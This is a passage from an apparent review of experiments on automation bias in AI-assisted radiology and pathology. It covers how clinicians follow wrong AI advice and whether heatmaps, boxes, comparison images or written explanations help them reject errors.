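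Al-Bazzaz and colleagues saw the same pattern on a larger set. Three radiologists, working in pairs and discussing doubtful cases together, read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. At least six weeks later, they read them again with AI. Specificity rose from 67% to 86%, while sensitivity fell from 81% to 75%. With the software, they missed 39 cancers that they had caught without it, and caught 16 that they had missed. In the individual readings, the radiologists changed 168 assessments from suspicious to clear and only 6 from clear to suspicious. Of the 168 changes to clear, 111 were right, and in the other 57 the radiologist dismissed a cancer.

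The software had made these radiologists less willing to recall anyone, which helped the healthy women but harmed some of those with cancer. The same shift could explain both of Taib and colleagues' results. Hall reports that Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an accompanying editorial, thought instead that the experienced readers had used good judgement on the false marks. The eye tracking gives little support for this, since the readers' average fixation on these cases shortened from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, and Taib and colleagues describe a quicker, more superficial review.

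The design also has a weakness, because every reader did the unaided round first and no group read the mammograms twice without AI. If readers became less suspicious the second time, they would have cleared more healthy women and missed more cancers even if the software had no influence. Their eye movements changed only on cases where the software was wrong, which counts against this explanation, but readers can become less willing to recall women without changing how they look at the images.

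### Where the marks draw the eye

Another eye-tracking study, from the Netherlands, had a more encouraging result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues compared readings of screening mammograms with and without AI. According to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had breast cancer, and spent more time on the regions containing actual lesions when they had AI support.

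Hall (2025) reports a 4% improvement in the area under the curve, a measure of how well radiologists rank cancers as more suspicious than healthy cases. Sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught), specificity and reading time showed no clear change.

AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that the radiologists spent more time on lesions and less on the rest of the breast. This helps when the software has marked the lesion but is harmful when the cancer lies elsewhere in the breast. These findings are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues, who looked separately at the software's mistakes, because the Dutch results average over all the cases, most of which the software presumably got right. Jessie Gommers told RSNA that a low score probably reassured readers and let them move quickly through clearly normal cases. The same reassurance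 might lead a reader to miss a cancer that the software had scored too low, though Gommers considers the risk relatively small because AI can read mammograms about as well as radiologists do.

### Follow-up that patients did not need

Other experiments also found commission errors, in which readers followed the AI's false alarms. In the study by Bernstein and colleagues, a sham AI called eight healthy films abnormal. Radiologists recommended a needless CT scan for these films 51.4% of the time when reading alone and 80.5% to 86.0% of the time with the AI. The AI gave only a verdict of "abnormal", with no score to suggest that the suspicion was mild. This may be why the radiologists' false alarms rose while those of the British mammogram readers fell.

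Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) tested false alarms on brain scans in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst, and a harmless loop in a vessel can look like one. Nine radiologists, three at each of three levels of experience, read 20 scans with and without commercial software, with an average of 45 days between readings. The software put at least one false mark on ten of the scans. Each radiologist read half the scans with AI first and half without it first, which protects the comparison from the practice effects that could have affected the mammogram readers.

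Only the inexperienced readers, residents with a year or less of neuroradiology, changed their ratings markedly. Reading alone, they rated the falsely marked spots as certainly not aneurysms in 19 of 30 readings, compared with 7 of 30 when they used the software. For moderately experienced readers the count fell from 18 to 14, which could be chance, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

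Moving from "certainly absent" to "likely absent" by itself looks more like anchoring than a mistake about the diagnosis. But the residents also acted on it, recommending a follow-up scan for these spots in 22 readings with the software, compared with 10 of 30 without it.

Some of this may be caution about the law rather than belief in the AI's result. Two radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it. Bernstein and colleagues tested something similar by telling readers in some sessions that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that it would be deleted. Readers made needless recommendations more often when the result would stay on file (86.0% against 80.5%).

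Kim and colleagues did not test how readers respond when the software misses an aneurysm, because it had found all 12 in the set. Many of the readers assumed that a commercial product must be tuned to catch nearly everything, and they worried little about what it might miss. This is worrying given what happened to the mammogram readers.

### Pathologists against the clock

In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then with AI. The AI was a real model, accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest. The researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. A common kind of DNA test needs that proportion of tumour cells.

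Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 67 crossed the threshold to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38 (about 7% of the 560). The switches therefore caused slightly more errors than they corrected, even though the average estimate moved closer to the truth.

For half of the images, the experts had only ten seconds. They made 19 wrong switches under this time pressure and 19 without it, but the estimates involved were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) report that the relative weight the experts put on the AI's advice in these cases, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.58 without pressure and 0.65 with it. With 19 cases in each condition,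 both comparisons are at most suggestive. Across all the estimates, however, the weight rose from 0.48 without pressure to 0.54 with it, which is unlikely to be due to chance. A countdown is also a crude imitation of a busy laboratory, where the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

The experts could partly tell good advice from bad. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate and 0.30 when it was further away, so the experts still moved somewhat toward the worse advice.

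These figures probably make the experts look more discerning than they were. Estimates of tumour cells vary a lot, and an expert whose first estimate was far off will often get closer to the truth on a second look, with or without advice. If the AI happened to be close to the truth, the improvement looks like following good advice. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading this can be. Radiologists who did badly alone seemed to benefit more from AI when the researchers measured unaided performance and benefit on the same cases, but the link was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases.

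The same variation could inflate the 7%. An expert who first estimated 22% might have estimated 28% two weeks later without any advice, yet would count as wrongly following an AI estimate of 35%. A group that made both estimates without AI advice would have shown how often this happens.

### Why the rates differ so much

These figures depend heavily on the denominator, as in the invented set of 100 X-rays. The 7% is a share of all estimates made with AI, including those where the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The mammography figures cover only the images the AI got wrong.

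| Experiment | What the rate counts | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | wrong ratings on mammograms with a wrong suggestion | not measured | 54.5% to 80.2% |
| Taib and colleagues | cancers missed, where the AI missed them | 29% | 61% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | cancers missed, where the AI said "normal" | 2.7% | 20.7% to 33.0% |
| Bernstein and colleagues | needless scans, where the AI said "abnormal" | 51.4% | 80.5% to 86.0% |
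| Kim and colleagues, inexperienced readers | needless follow-up of false marks | 33% | 73% |
| Rosbach and colleagues | right first estimates wrongly overturned, out of all estimates with AI | does not apply | 7% |

The results differ much less when they are put on a common denominator. The typical British screener missed 4 or 5 more cancers because the software did not mark them, which is about 7.5% of the 60 mammograms. In the chest X-ray experiment, going by the highest rates, wrong advice added about 1.2 missed cancers and 2.8 needless scans per reader, or 4.4% of the 90 films. These are net changes rather than counts of overturned answers, but they are close to the pathologists' 7%. A smaller denominator would raise the pathologists' rate. If the AI had been on the wrong side of the threshold for 5 of the 20 tissue images, and the experts had first been right in 100 of the resulting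 140 estimates, the same 38 wrong switches would give a rate of 38%.

The AI's error rate also differed between experiments. It was wrong on 13% of the chest X-rays, 30% of the later mammograms in the German-led experiment and 47% of those in the British one. Rosbach and colleagues point out that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% that an earlier review found in other medical specialties, and see this as a sign that automation bias is robust. The agreement is weak evidence, since studies with different error rates and mostly different kinds of task could arrive at similar percentages by coincidence.

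The measured rate also depends on how a study defines automation bias. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment with radiology residents, any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion counted, even if the resident would have given it anyway. Rosbach and colleagues counted an answer only if it had initially been right.

Finally, influence is more likely to register as an error in some tasks than in others. A reader choosing among several BI-RADS categories can be wrong by moving one step, but a pathologist can raise an estimate from 40% to 60% without crossing the threshold, so even a change that large isn't counted.

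### How far experience protects

Experience helped in most of these experiments, but it did not fully protect readers. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists in the German-led study gave the wrong category more than half the time. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment by Pesapane and colleagues in which the rate of automation bias was 41.7% among the least experienced readers and 30.0% among the most experienced. Among the pathologists, the weight given to the AI's advice fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, or 0.18 from bottom to top. Only two of the 28 pathologists had less than five years' experience, so the lower end of that estimate is uncertain.

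Confidence protects less reliably. Pathologists who were more confident when working alone relied slightly less on the AI, but those who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. Using the AI also raised the pathologists' average confidence from 3.30 to 3.64 on a five-point scale.

Experience may protect better against false marks than against missing ones. Very experienced readers of brain scans hardly reacted to false marks, while British screeners with a median of 14 years' experience missed almost half of the cancers they had found alone. An expert can look at a marked spot and recognise a harmless vessel, but an unmarked cancer has no mark to check. This explanation is a guess, because no experiment here has compared junior and senior readers on both kinds of error.

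In the largest of these studies, Yu and colleagues analysed 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays. Years in practice, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict how much AI would help or harm a given radiologist, but errors by the AI did make performance worse. However, the study measured the overall effect of AI, including cases where it was right. Experienced radiologists may ignore more of the AI's bad advice but also more of its good advice, and the two effects could cancel out.

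In the brain-scan experiment, the residents were the most likely to order a needless scan because of a false mark, but they also gained the most from the software. They found every aneurysm with it, up from 69% when they read alone, while the more experienced groups had little room to improve.

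## Whether heatmaps, boxes and example images help people reject wrong answers

Few experiments have found that visual explanations help people reject wrong answers, although they should be most useful then, because they give the user something to disagree with. In one mammography experiment that did find a benefit, radiologists followed wrong advice about half as often when they also saw heatmaps. Where visual explanations improved people's decisions about images, they mostly did so when the model was right.

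### How a Grad-CAM heatmap is made

Many of these experiments used Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). Its original paper had more than 20,000 citations when Müller (2024) reviewed the field in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which pass small pattern detectors over an image in a series of layers. The last layer produces coarse grids called feature maps, each recording how strongly one detector responded in each part of the image. ResNet-34, a widely used network, ends with 512 maps of 7 by 7 cells when the input is 224 pixels square.

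To make a heatmap for the answer "nodule", the software goes through five steps:

1. It runs the image through the network and stores the feature maps and the score for "nodule".
2. It calculates how much the score would change if the response in each cell of each map rose slightly. These rates of change are the gradients.
3. It averages the gradients across each map, which gives the map a single weight. A positive weight means that the pattern counts toward "nodule", and a negative weight means that it counts against.
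4. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the results cell by cell, and sets any negative total to zero.
5. It stretches the grid to the size of the image and colours it, usually with red for the highest values.

If A(k, cell) is the response of detector k in a cell, steps 3 and 4 are:

weight(k) = average over all cells of ∂score / ∂A(k, cell)

heat(cell) = max(0, sum over k of weight(k) × A(k, cell))

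Suppose a tiny network has just two detectors and four cells. One detector responds to round grey spots and has a weight of 0.5. The other responds to rib edges and has a weight of −0.25. (Detectors in real networks rarely have such tidy meanings.)

| Part of the film | Round-spot response | Rib-edge response | Weighted total | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Upper right | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
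| Lower left | 8 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Lower right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The heatmap is brightest in the lower left, where the film has a round grey spot. Either a nodule or a nipple there would produce the 8 in the table. The calculation does not use the true diagnosis, so a wrong answer gets a heatmap as neat as a right one.

The display also leaves out information that could have raised doubts. Setting negative totals to zero hides evidence against the answer, such as the −1 in the upper left. Many programs then rescale the colours so that the hottest cell is always bright red. If every response in the table were a tenth as strong, the picture would look the same, even though the evidence would be much weaker. Smooth colouring also makes the map look more precise than it is. On a chest film 35 cm wide, each of the seven cells across the grid covers 5 cm, which is wider than any nodule.

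A heatmap can even look right for reasons unrelated to the patient. *Медицинский ИИ научился рисовать красивые тепловые карты* ("Medical AI has learned to draw beautiful heatmaps", 2026), a Russian news report, describes an audit of four vision-language models, including MedGemma and MAIRA-2, by researchers in Hyderabad. They compared maps of the models' attention with the areas that radiologists had marked on chest X-rays. Attention maps are calculated differently from other heatmaps, but users read them in the same way. On typical cases, the maps matched the radiologists' marks no better than a template of where the abnormality usually occurs. The maps from MAIRA-2 and MedGemma clearly depended on the individual image only in unusual cases.

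Fluid around the lungs usually collects at the bottom of the chest. A doctor who sees a heatmap highlight that area may conclude that the model has found fluid in this patient, even though a simple template would have highlighted the same area. In a parallel test on 124 cases, radiologists judged the heatmaps differently from the automatic score, and a broad pattern that made clinical sense could convince them more than a precise one.

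### Heatmaps on mammograms with altered advice

The best evidence that heatmaps help people reject wrong answers comes from a mammography experiment by Pesapane and colleagues, described in AuntMinnieEurope. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, then with AI advice, then with AI advice and Grad-CAM heatmaps. The researchers had secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, making them wrong but believable. When the radiologists saw the altered advice before giving their own answer, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and in 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them. The drop was almost as large when they saw the advice afterwards.

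The least experienced pair of radiologists improved the most with heatmaps, following 20.0% of the altered recommendations, down from 41.7%. The most experienced pair still followed about one in six, down from 30.0%.

The order of the sessions weakens this result, as it did for the British screeners. AuntMinnieEurope calls the three conditions sequential, so everyone seems to have read with heatmaps last. By then the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice and seen plenty of advice that was off by one category. A gap of at least a month between sessions would help them forget individual images, but they could still remember that this AI was often slightly wrong.

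The altered advice creates a more serious problem, because a heatmap from the unaltered model can hint that the displayed rating is false. Suppose the model rated a mammogram as category 4, suspicious, because of a spiky mass, and the researchers changed the displayed rating to 3, probably benign. The heatmap would still highlight the mass, giving the radiologist a clue that the model had responded to something suspicious. A model that really made this mistake would not provide that clue, because its heatmap and rating would come from the same faulty calculation. The objection would be weaker if the researchers had computed each heatmap for the altered category, which is possible when a model has a separate score for each category. Otherwise, the experiment partly tested whether radiologists notice when a rating and a heatmap disagree.

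It is also unclear whether the heatmaps made the radiologists better at telling right advice from wrong or just more sceptical of all advice. On the mammograms with unaltered advice, their accuracy was 86.2% when reading alone and 90.1% with advice and heatmaps, so the combination helped. Finding out whether the heatmaps also led them to reject right advice would require comparing the 90.1% with their accuracy on the same mammograms with advice alone.

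The size of the effect is also uncertain. The raw counts imply that heatmaps multiplied the odds of following altered advice by 0.38, but the researchers' adjusted estimate is 0.56, a smaller benefit. With only six readers, one or two unusual people could change the result a lot. Heatmaps may well have helped these radiologists, but the experiment is weak evidence that they would halve overreliance on a model's own mistakes.

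A smaller mammography experiment, *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, was less encouraging. Four radiologists classified 200 cropped images of BI-RADS 4 lesions as benign or malignant. Heatmaps alone did not improve their accuracy, but adding a statement of the model's certainty to the heatmaps improved it by 2.8%.

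### Boxes and comparison images on chest X-rays

A much larger experiment compared two kinds of visual explanation among 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and the rest in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a simulated AI, which was right on six and wrong on two. Some physicians, chosen at random, saw boxes around the regions that supposedly led to the advice. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis next to the patient's, with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists prepared all the explanations, including those for the wrong advice.

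| | Boxes | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Seconds spent on right advice | 19.0 | 22.7 |
| Seconds spent on wrong advice | 19.6 | 23.5 |

Boxes were clearly better than comparison images when the advice was right. When it was wrong, both groups did badly, and the experiment was too small to show which did worse. Physicians given wrong advice were correct in 45 of 191 diagnoses with boxes (24%) and 62 of 238 with comparison images (26%). Those counts are compatible with anything from boxes lowering accuracy by about 11 percentage points, relative to comparison images, to boxes raising it by about 6.

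The experiment also can't show whether either display was better or worse than no display, because every physician saw one of them. The physicians didn't record a diagnosis before they saw the advice, so their wrong answers probably include mistakes they would have made anyway.

The researchers also measured how quickly each physician's diagnosis moved toward or away from the AI's advice, and called quick agreement "reliance without verification". Boxes increased it whether the advice was right or wrong. This fits the view that displays persuade people regardless of the quality of the answer, but speed is an ambiguous measure because a box shows the physician where to look. Someone who checks the marked spot carefully may still finish sooner than someone who has to compare two whole X-rays. Accuracy is better evidence that checking did not go well, since physicians who saw boxes around a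 wrong finding gave the correct diagnosis less than a quarter of the time.

The benefit of boxes also depended on the AI's stated confidence, which varied at random between 65% and 94%. When the advice was right, boxes helped non-radiologists more than comparison images did, but only when the stated confidence was at least 80%. For radiologists, boxes had a clear advantage only when it was below 80%. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists found high-confidence boxes especially persuasive, and that radiologists were especially sceptical of low-confidence comparison images.

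However, the researchers changed the explanations along with the confidence number. At high confidence, the boxes fitted the abnormality more tightly and the comparison images showed more classic cases. A radiologist who rejected a low-confidence comparison image may have been reacting to the number or to a picture that didn't look much like the disease.

Physicians who saw boxes were right in 75.7% of all their diagnoses, against 70.7% for those who saw comparison images. Taking the table's figures at face value, physicians with boxes were 7.5 points more accurate when the AI's advice was right and 2.5 points less accurate when it was wrong, so comparison images would give higher overall accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than three-quarters of the time. Someone who thinks the danger of overreliance is overstated could reasonably choose boxes on that basis, but that would not make them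 a safeguard against errors.

Other results need the same caution. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an experiment by Susanne Gaube and colleagues in which annotated advice made internal and emergency medicine physicians more accurate but helped radiologists only slightly. All the advice behind that finding was correct, so the experiment could not have detected overreliance. Yesil (2026), in *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans*, also reports that visual annotations helped clinicians. Ignoring correct advice reduced their accuracy more than trusting wrong advice did, so simply agreeing with the advice more often would raise accuracy.

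### Heatmaps that should have given the model away

Heatmaps were meant to expose models that rely on shortcuts, so defenders of explainable AI could call these tests unfair. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested that use of heatmaps in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure from written case descriptions and chest X-rays. Some saw predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. The accompanying heatmaps highlighted parts of the X-ray irrelevant to the diagnosis, so an attentive clinician had a reason to distrust the model.

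The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points when shown alone and by 9.1 points when shown with heatmaps. The difference of about 2 points could be chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), and even at the top of that interval, heatmaps would have undone less than two-thirds of the loss in accuracy. With an ordinary model, accuracy rose by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them.

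This result counts against heatmaps more than their failures on plausible errors such as the nipple shadow, because here the heatmaps contained a warning that most clinicians apparently failed to act on. They may not have known that a model can base a diagnosis on a patient's age, or they may have assumed it had detected something in the highlighted area that they could not see. Training might help with both, as Cinà and colleagues would argue, but users without it would still be unprotected.

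### Birds, dogs, hotels and mushrooms

Experiments with ordinary images can include many more errors than a radiologist could review in a few hours. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier's labels were right. Participants saw each picture with the classifier's label (such as "lorikeet") and its confidence score. The labels were wrong for two-thirds of the images in the full set. The researchers had caused half of these errors by making tiny changes to the images.

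Each participant saw one of five displays. The first group saw only the label and the confidence score. The second group also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, and the third also saw a heatmap from extremal perturbation, a method that searches for the set of pixels that most strongly supports the label. The fourth group also saw a map of the most noticeable object in the picture, made by a separate program that didn't use the classifier. The fifth group also saw the three most similar training images with the same label.

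| Display | Accuracy on everyday images | Accuracy on dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Grad-CAM made almost no difference on everyday images. It also did no better than the map of the most noticeable object, which contained no information about the classifier. Grad-CAM therefore gave participants no useful insight into how the classifier had reached its answer. On dog breeds, no display improved accuracy, and two made it significantly worse.

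Accuracy was higher with heatmaps when Nguyen and colleagues left out the doctored images and weighted the rest to match the original collection of everyday pictures, in which most labels are right. Participants who saw only the label and confidence score were 84.8% accurate, compared with up to 88.8% for those who saw heatmaps. The map that ignored the classifier also improved accuracy. We would expect these gains if the maps simply made people say "yes" more often, but they don't prove it, because the weighting also changed the mix of easy and hard images.

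On the dog pictures, weighted in the same way, the simple rule of accepting every label with a confidence of at least 50% gave an accuracy of 81.1%, while people who could see the pictures averaged about 76%.

The similar images raised accuracy by almost 4 points on everyday images but lowered it by more than 4 on dogs. Most people can look at three lorikeets and see that the bird in the picture is something else. But if the classifier has confused two similar breeds, three dogs of the wrong breed may look very like the dog in the picture, so someone who doesn't know which details separate the breeds will accept the label.

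A heatmap can also be drawn for a pair of images, to highlight the areas that made them score as similar. Wazzan, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of AI-Generated Visual Explanations on Decision-Making for Image Matching*, tested this on TraffickCam, a search engine that helps investigators of human trafficking identify hotel rooms from photographs. The user submits a photograph and looks through similar ones from a large database. In one example, the heatmap highlighted the decorative scarves across two beds, but on closer inspection the scarves had different stripes, so the rooms did not match.

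A highlight like that is easy to check, but the heatmaps changed neither accuracy nor confidence. People who understood reverse image search well did better on the task and used the heatmaps less than the others. They tended to use the heatmaps to verify a match they already had in mind.

This experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. Wazzan and colleagues analysed only 26 people without heatmaps and 19 with them, on four photographs each. The heatmaps were optional, and the researchers excluded seven people who never opened one, about a quarter of those who could have. After that exclusion, the two groups were no longer random, and people who choose to open a heatmap may differ from those who don't.

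The clearest success outside medicine comes from *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior* (Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues, 2023). In a virtual mushroom hunt, 410 people had to pick edible mushrooms and leave poisonous ones, with the help of an app that identified each mushroom from an image. Participants who also saw heatmaps and example images made better decisions than those who saw only the app's answer, and their trust matched the app's reliability more closely. A lesson on how the AI worked did not affect performance.

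Because these participants saw both kinds of display, it is unclear whether the heatmaps helped. The results on everyday images suggest that the example images may have produced most of the effect. Comparing a mushroom with pictures of a known species is also a sensible way to check its identity, at least when the two species look different.

### What happens across many experiments

Mixed results like these are normal in the field. Müller reviewed 68 experiments on how saliency maps affect human performance, and found some benefits, many null results and some cases of harm. The results vary partly because the tasks differ. Müller distinguishes AI-focused tasks, in which people judge the model, for instance by predicting its answers or looking for biases, from image-focused tasks, in which people judge the image with the model's help, as a radiologist does.

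In AI-focused tasks, saliency maps usually helped only when the model was wrong. They helped less often in image-focused tasks, and then usually only when the model was right. So a heatmap may help an engineer discover that a model tends to focus on surgical staples, but not help a doctor reject that model's answer about the next patient. This supports Marzyeh Ghassemi's proposal to reserve explanations for audits.

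Müller's review also found that the choice of heatmap method and the quality of the map made surprisingly little difference, which suggests that better algorithms alone won't solve the problem. Developers often test heatmaps by measuring how well they overlap with an outline a person has drawn around the object. Nguyen and colleagues found that these scores poorly predicted how well people performed with the maps.

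Müller did not exclude experiments for poor design or small size, so some of the null results come from experiments that were too small to find an effect. The pattern by task is harder to explain this way. Müller left out experiments with simulated explanations, including one with 220 physicians that also found a clear benefit only when the advice was right.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a more recent review, covered only studies in which healthcare professionals evaluated explanations of medical images, and found 51. Heatmaps and similar displays often improved clinicians' opinions of a system, but their effect on decisions and on automation bias was unclear. Example images looked more promising, as did explanations based on concepts that clinicians recognise, such as the shape of a lesion's border.

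Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence fragile. They automatically rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, and the mammography experiment, with six radiologists, would get the same rating. The advantage of example images is therefore tentative. In the much larger experiment with 220 physicians, comparison images led to fewer correct diagnoses than boxes when the advice was right, and to no clear improvement when it was wrong.

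### Why a route helps where a highlight does not

In two experiments mentioned earlier, explanations helped at different levels of difficulty. The routes that Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted helped only in hard mazes, while the words that Zhang and colleagues highlighted helped on easy biographies but not on the hardest ones. The mazes and the biographies were hard for different reasons, which explains most of the apparent contradiction.

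A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but a route drawn on it is quick to check. People can solve an easy maze themselves, so there is little overreliance for a drawn route to prevent.

A hard biography might take only a few seconds to read but may fit several professions equally well. Highlighting the words "research" and "students" does not help someone decide between a professor and a teacher who also does research. On an easy biography, a reader can often see that the highlighted words fit a different profession from the one the AI suggested. In both experiments, the display helped when people could recognise a wrong answer but might not otherwise have made the effort to do so.

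The same distinction applies to images:

| Task | What makes it hard | What the display adds | Does the display let the user test the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maze | A long search | A drawn route | Yes |
| Hard biography | The text fits several answers | The words that influenced the model | Rarely |
| Round spot on a chest film | A nipple and a nodule look alike | Colour over the spot | No |
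| Unfamiliar dog breed | Small differences between breeds | Three dogs of the suggested breed | Rarely |
| Everyday object | Usually little | Three pictures of the suggested object | Often |

In the earlier inequality, a drawn route lowers c, the effort of looking, and keeps d, the chance that a look reveals the error, close to 1. A heatmap also lowers c, because it shows the user where to look, but it does little to raise d when the wrong answer resembles the right one. If 5% of answers are wrong and each causes a loss of 200, as before, a glance at the highlighted spot that reveals only a tenth of the errors has an expected benefit of 0.05 × 0.1 × 200 = 1, compared with 10 if it revealed every error.

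The maze research supports this account. Across its five experiments, with 731 participants in total, overreliance depended on how hard the maze was and how hard the explanation was to use. The link to Zhang and colleagues is more speculative because it relies on comparing two separate experiments after the results were known. A better test would use one kind of image and vary separately how long the answer takes to find and how easily people can recognise it.

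A heatmap can give users reason to doubt an answer when it highlights something irrelevant, such as a staple, but the experiment with biased models suggests that clinicians may still not react.

Comparison images can do better because they show the user what the suggested answer should look like, but the choice of images matters. For the nipple film, three typical nodules would only confirm that nodules are round and grey. Adding pictures of nipple shadows would remind the reader that the mark could be one of those instead. Displays that draw every example from the predicted category, as in the experiments with dogs and chest X-rays, leave out such alternatives.

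## Written explanations, and users who cannot see the image

In one experiment with chest X-rays, doctors and medical students preferred written explanations to heatmaps, but they were worse at rejecting wrong AI suggestions when text was the only explanation they had. Unlike a heatmap, a written explanation can name the feature that supposedly supports the answer, so the user knows what to look for. But it can describe the image accurately and still be a bad reason for the answer. Users who cannot see the image can't check even the description.

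### Text and heatmaps on chest X-rays

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant read 80 films. Every film came with some background on the patient and one finding suggested by an AI, such as pneumonia, and the participant decided whether the finding was definitely present, maybe present or not present. The suggestion appeared alone for 20 films, with a Grad-CAM heatmap for 20, with a written explanation for 20, and with both for 20.

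The displays can be compared fairly because each film appeared equally often with each display, participants saw the displays in random order, and the suggestions were right 70% of the time with every display. The researchers told participants they were using four different AI models, but one model had made all the suggestions. Participants who scored in the top fifth earned double pay, which gave them a reason to be careful.

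A vision-language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports wrote the explanations. It chose the finding first, then wrote a reason for it in the style of a radiologist. The explanations could therefore be as fluent for wrong suggestions as for correct ones.

Accuracy across all the films did not differ significantly between the four displays. But when the AI's suggestion was wrong, participants were 7.3 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with text and a heatmap, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a heatmap alone. The larger difference is about one extra mistake for every 14 wrong suggestions. Participants agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone and an average of 63.8% of the time with the other displays.

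The overall scores were probably so close because text also increased agreement when the AI was right. If text lowers scores by 7.3 points on the 30% of suggestions that are wrong, a gain of about 3 points on the other 70% cancels the loss. With a model that was right 90% of the time, the same effects would put text about 2 points ahead overall, even though users would still accept more of the model's errors.

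After the experiment, participants ranked the four "models":

| Display | Average rank (1 is best) | Ranked first | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.85 | 38.9% | 2.2% |
| Text and heatmap | 2.05 | 40.0% | 8.9% |
| Suggestion only | 2.98 | 14.4% | 47.8% |
| Heatmap | 3.11 | 6.7% | 41.1% |

They also thought that the model with heatmaps was on average 17% less accurate than the model with text. A hospital that chose a display by asking its doctors would probably have picked one with text, and might well have left out the heatmap.

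Participants took longer with text, averaging 42.8 seconds per film, compared with 36.0 seconds with the suggestion alone and 39.6 with a heatmap. The text therefore did not work by saving them effort. They presumably spent much of the extra time reading, and that time did not help them catch the AI's mistakes.

The differences of 6 to 7 points are between text and the displays that included a heatmap, so they don't show that text is worse than no explanation, or that heatmaps are better than none. Some of the experiment's differences were also no longer statistically significant after Kayser and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

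### Accurate reasons for wrong answers

Accounting for the accuracy of the explanations makes the comparison with no explanation clearer. Three experienced radiologists rated every explanation on a seven-point scale. They rated how correctly it accounted for the suggestion if the suggestion was right, and how correctly it picked out features that would be relevant to the suggested finding if the suggestion was wrong, so a wrong suggestion could have an accurate explanation.

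Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the midpoint, which gives four combinations:

| Suggestion | Explanation | Their name for it | Example from the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | less accurate | revealing | a collapsed part of the lung that was not there, with poorly rated reasons |
| wrong | more accurate | misleading | bleeding in the lung that was not there, with highly rated reasons |
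| right | less accurate | confusing | inhaled material in the lung, with poorly rated reasons |
| right | more accurate | convincing | pneumonia, with highly rated reasons |

Wrong suggestions did the most harm when they came with a relatively accurate written explanation. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with them than when they saw no explanation.

On the nipple film, an explanation that mentions a round, well-defined density could mislead even a careful reader. The reader finds the density, which seems to confirm the answer. But the mistake is in calling the density a nodule, and the explanation gives no reason to prefer a nodule to a nipple. An explanation that mentioned a nonexistent density would have been less dangerous, because a reader who looked for it would have seen that it wasn't there.

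Heatmaps had a similar weakness. When the quality of the heatmap did not match the correctness of the suggestion (the misleading and confusing combinations), participants were 4.9 points less accurate than with no explanation. But they paid more attention to the quality of heatmaps than to the quality of text. When they correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated less accurate heatmaps as more useful, presumably because they took a highlight in a senseless place as a sign of error. Their ratings of text showed no such pattern.

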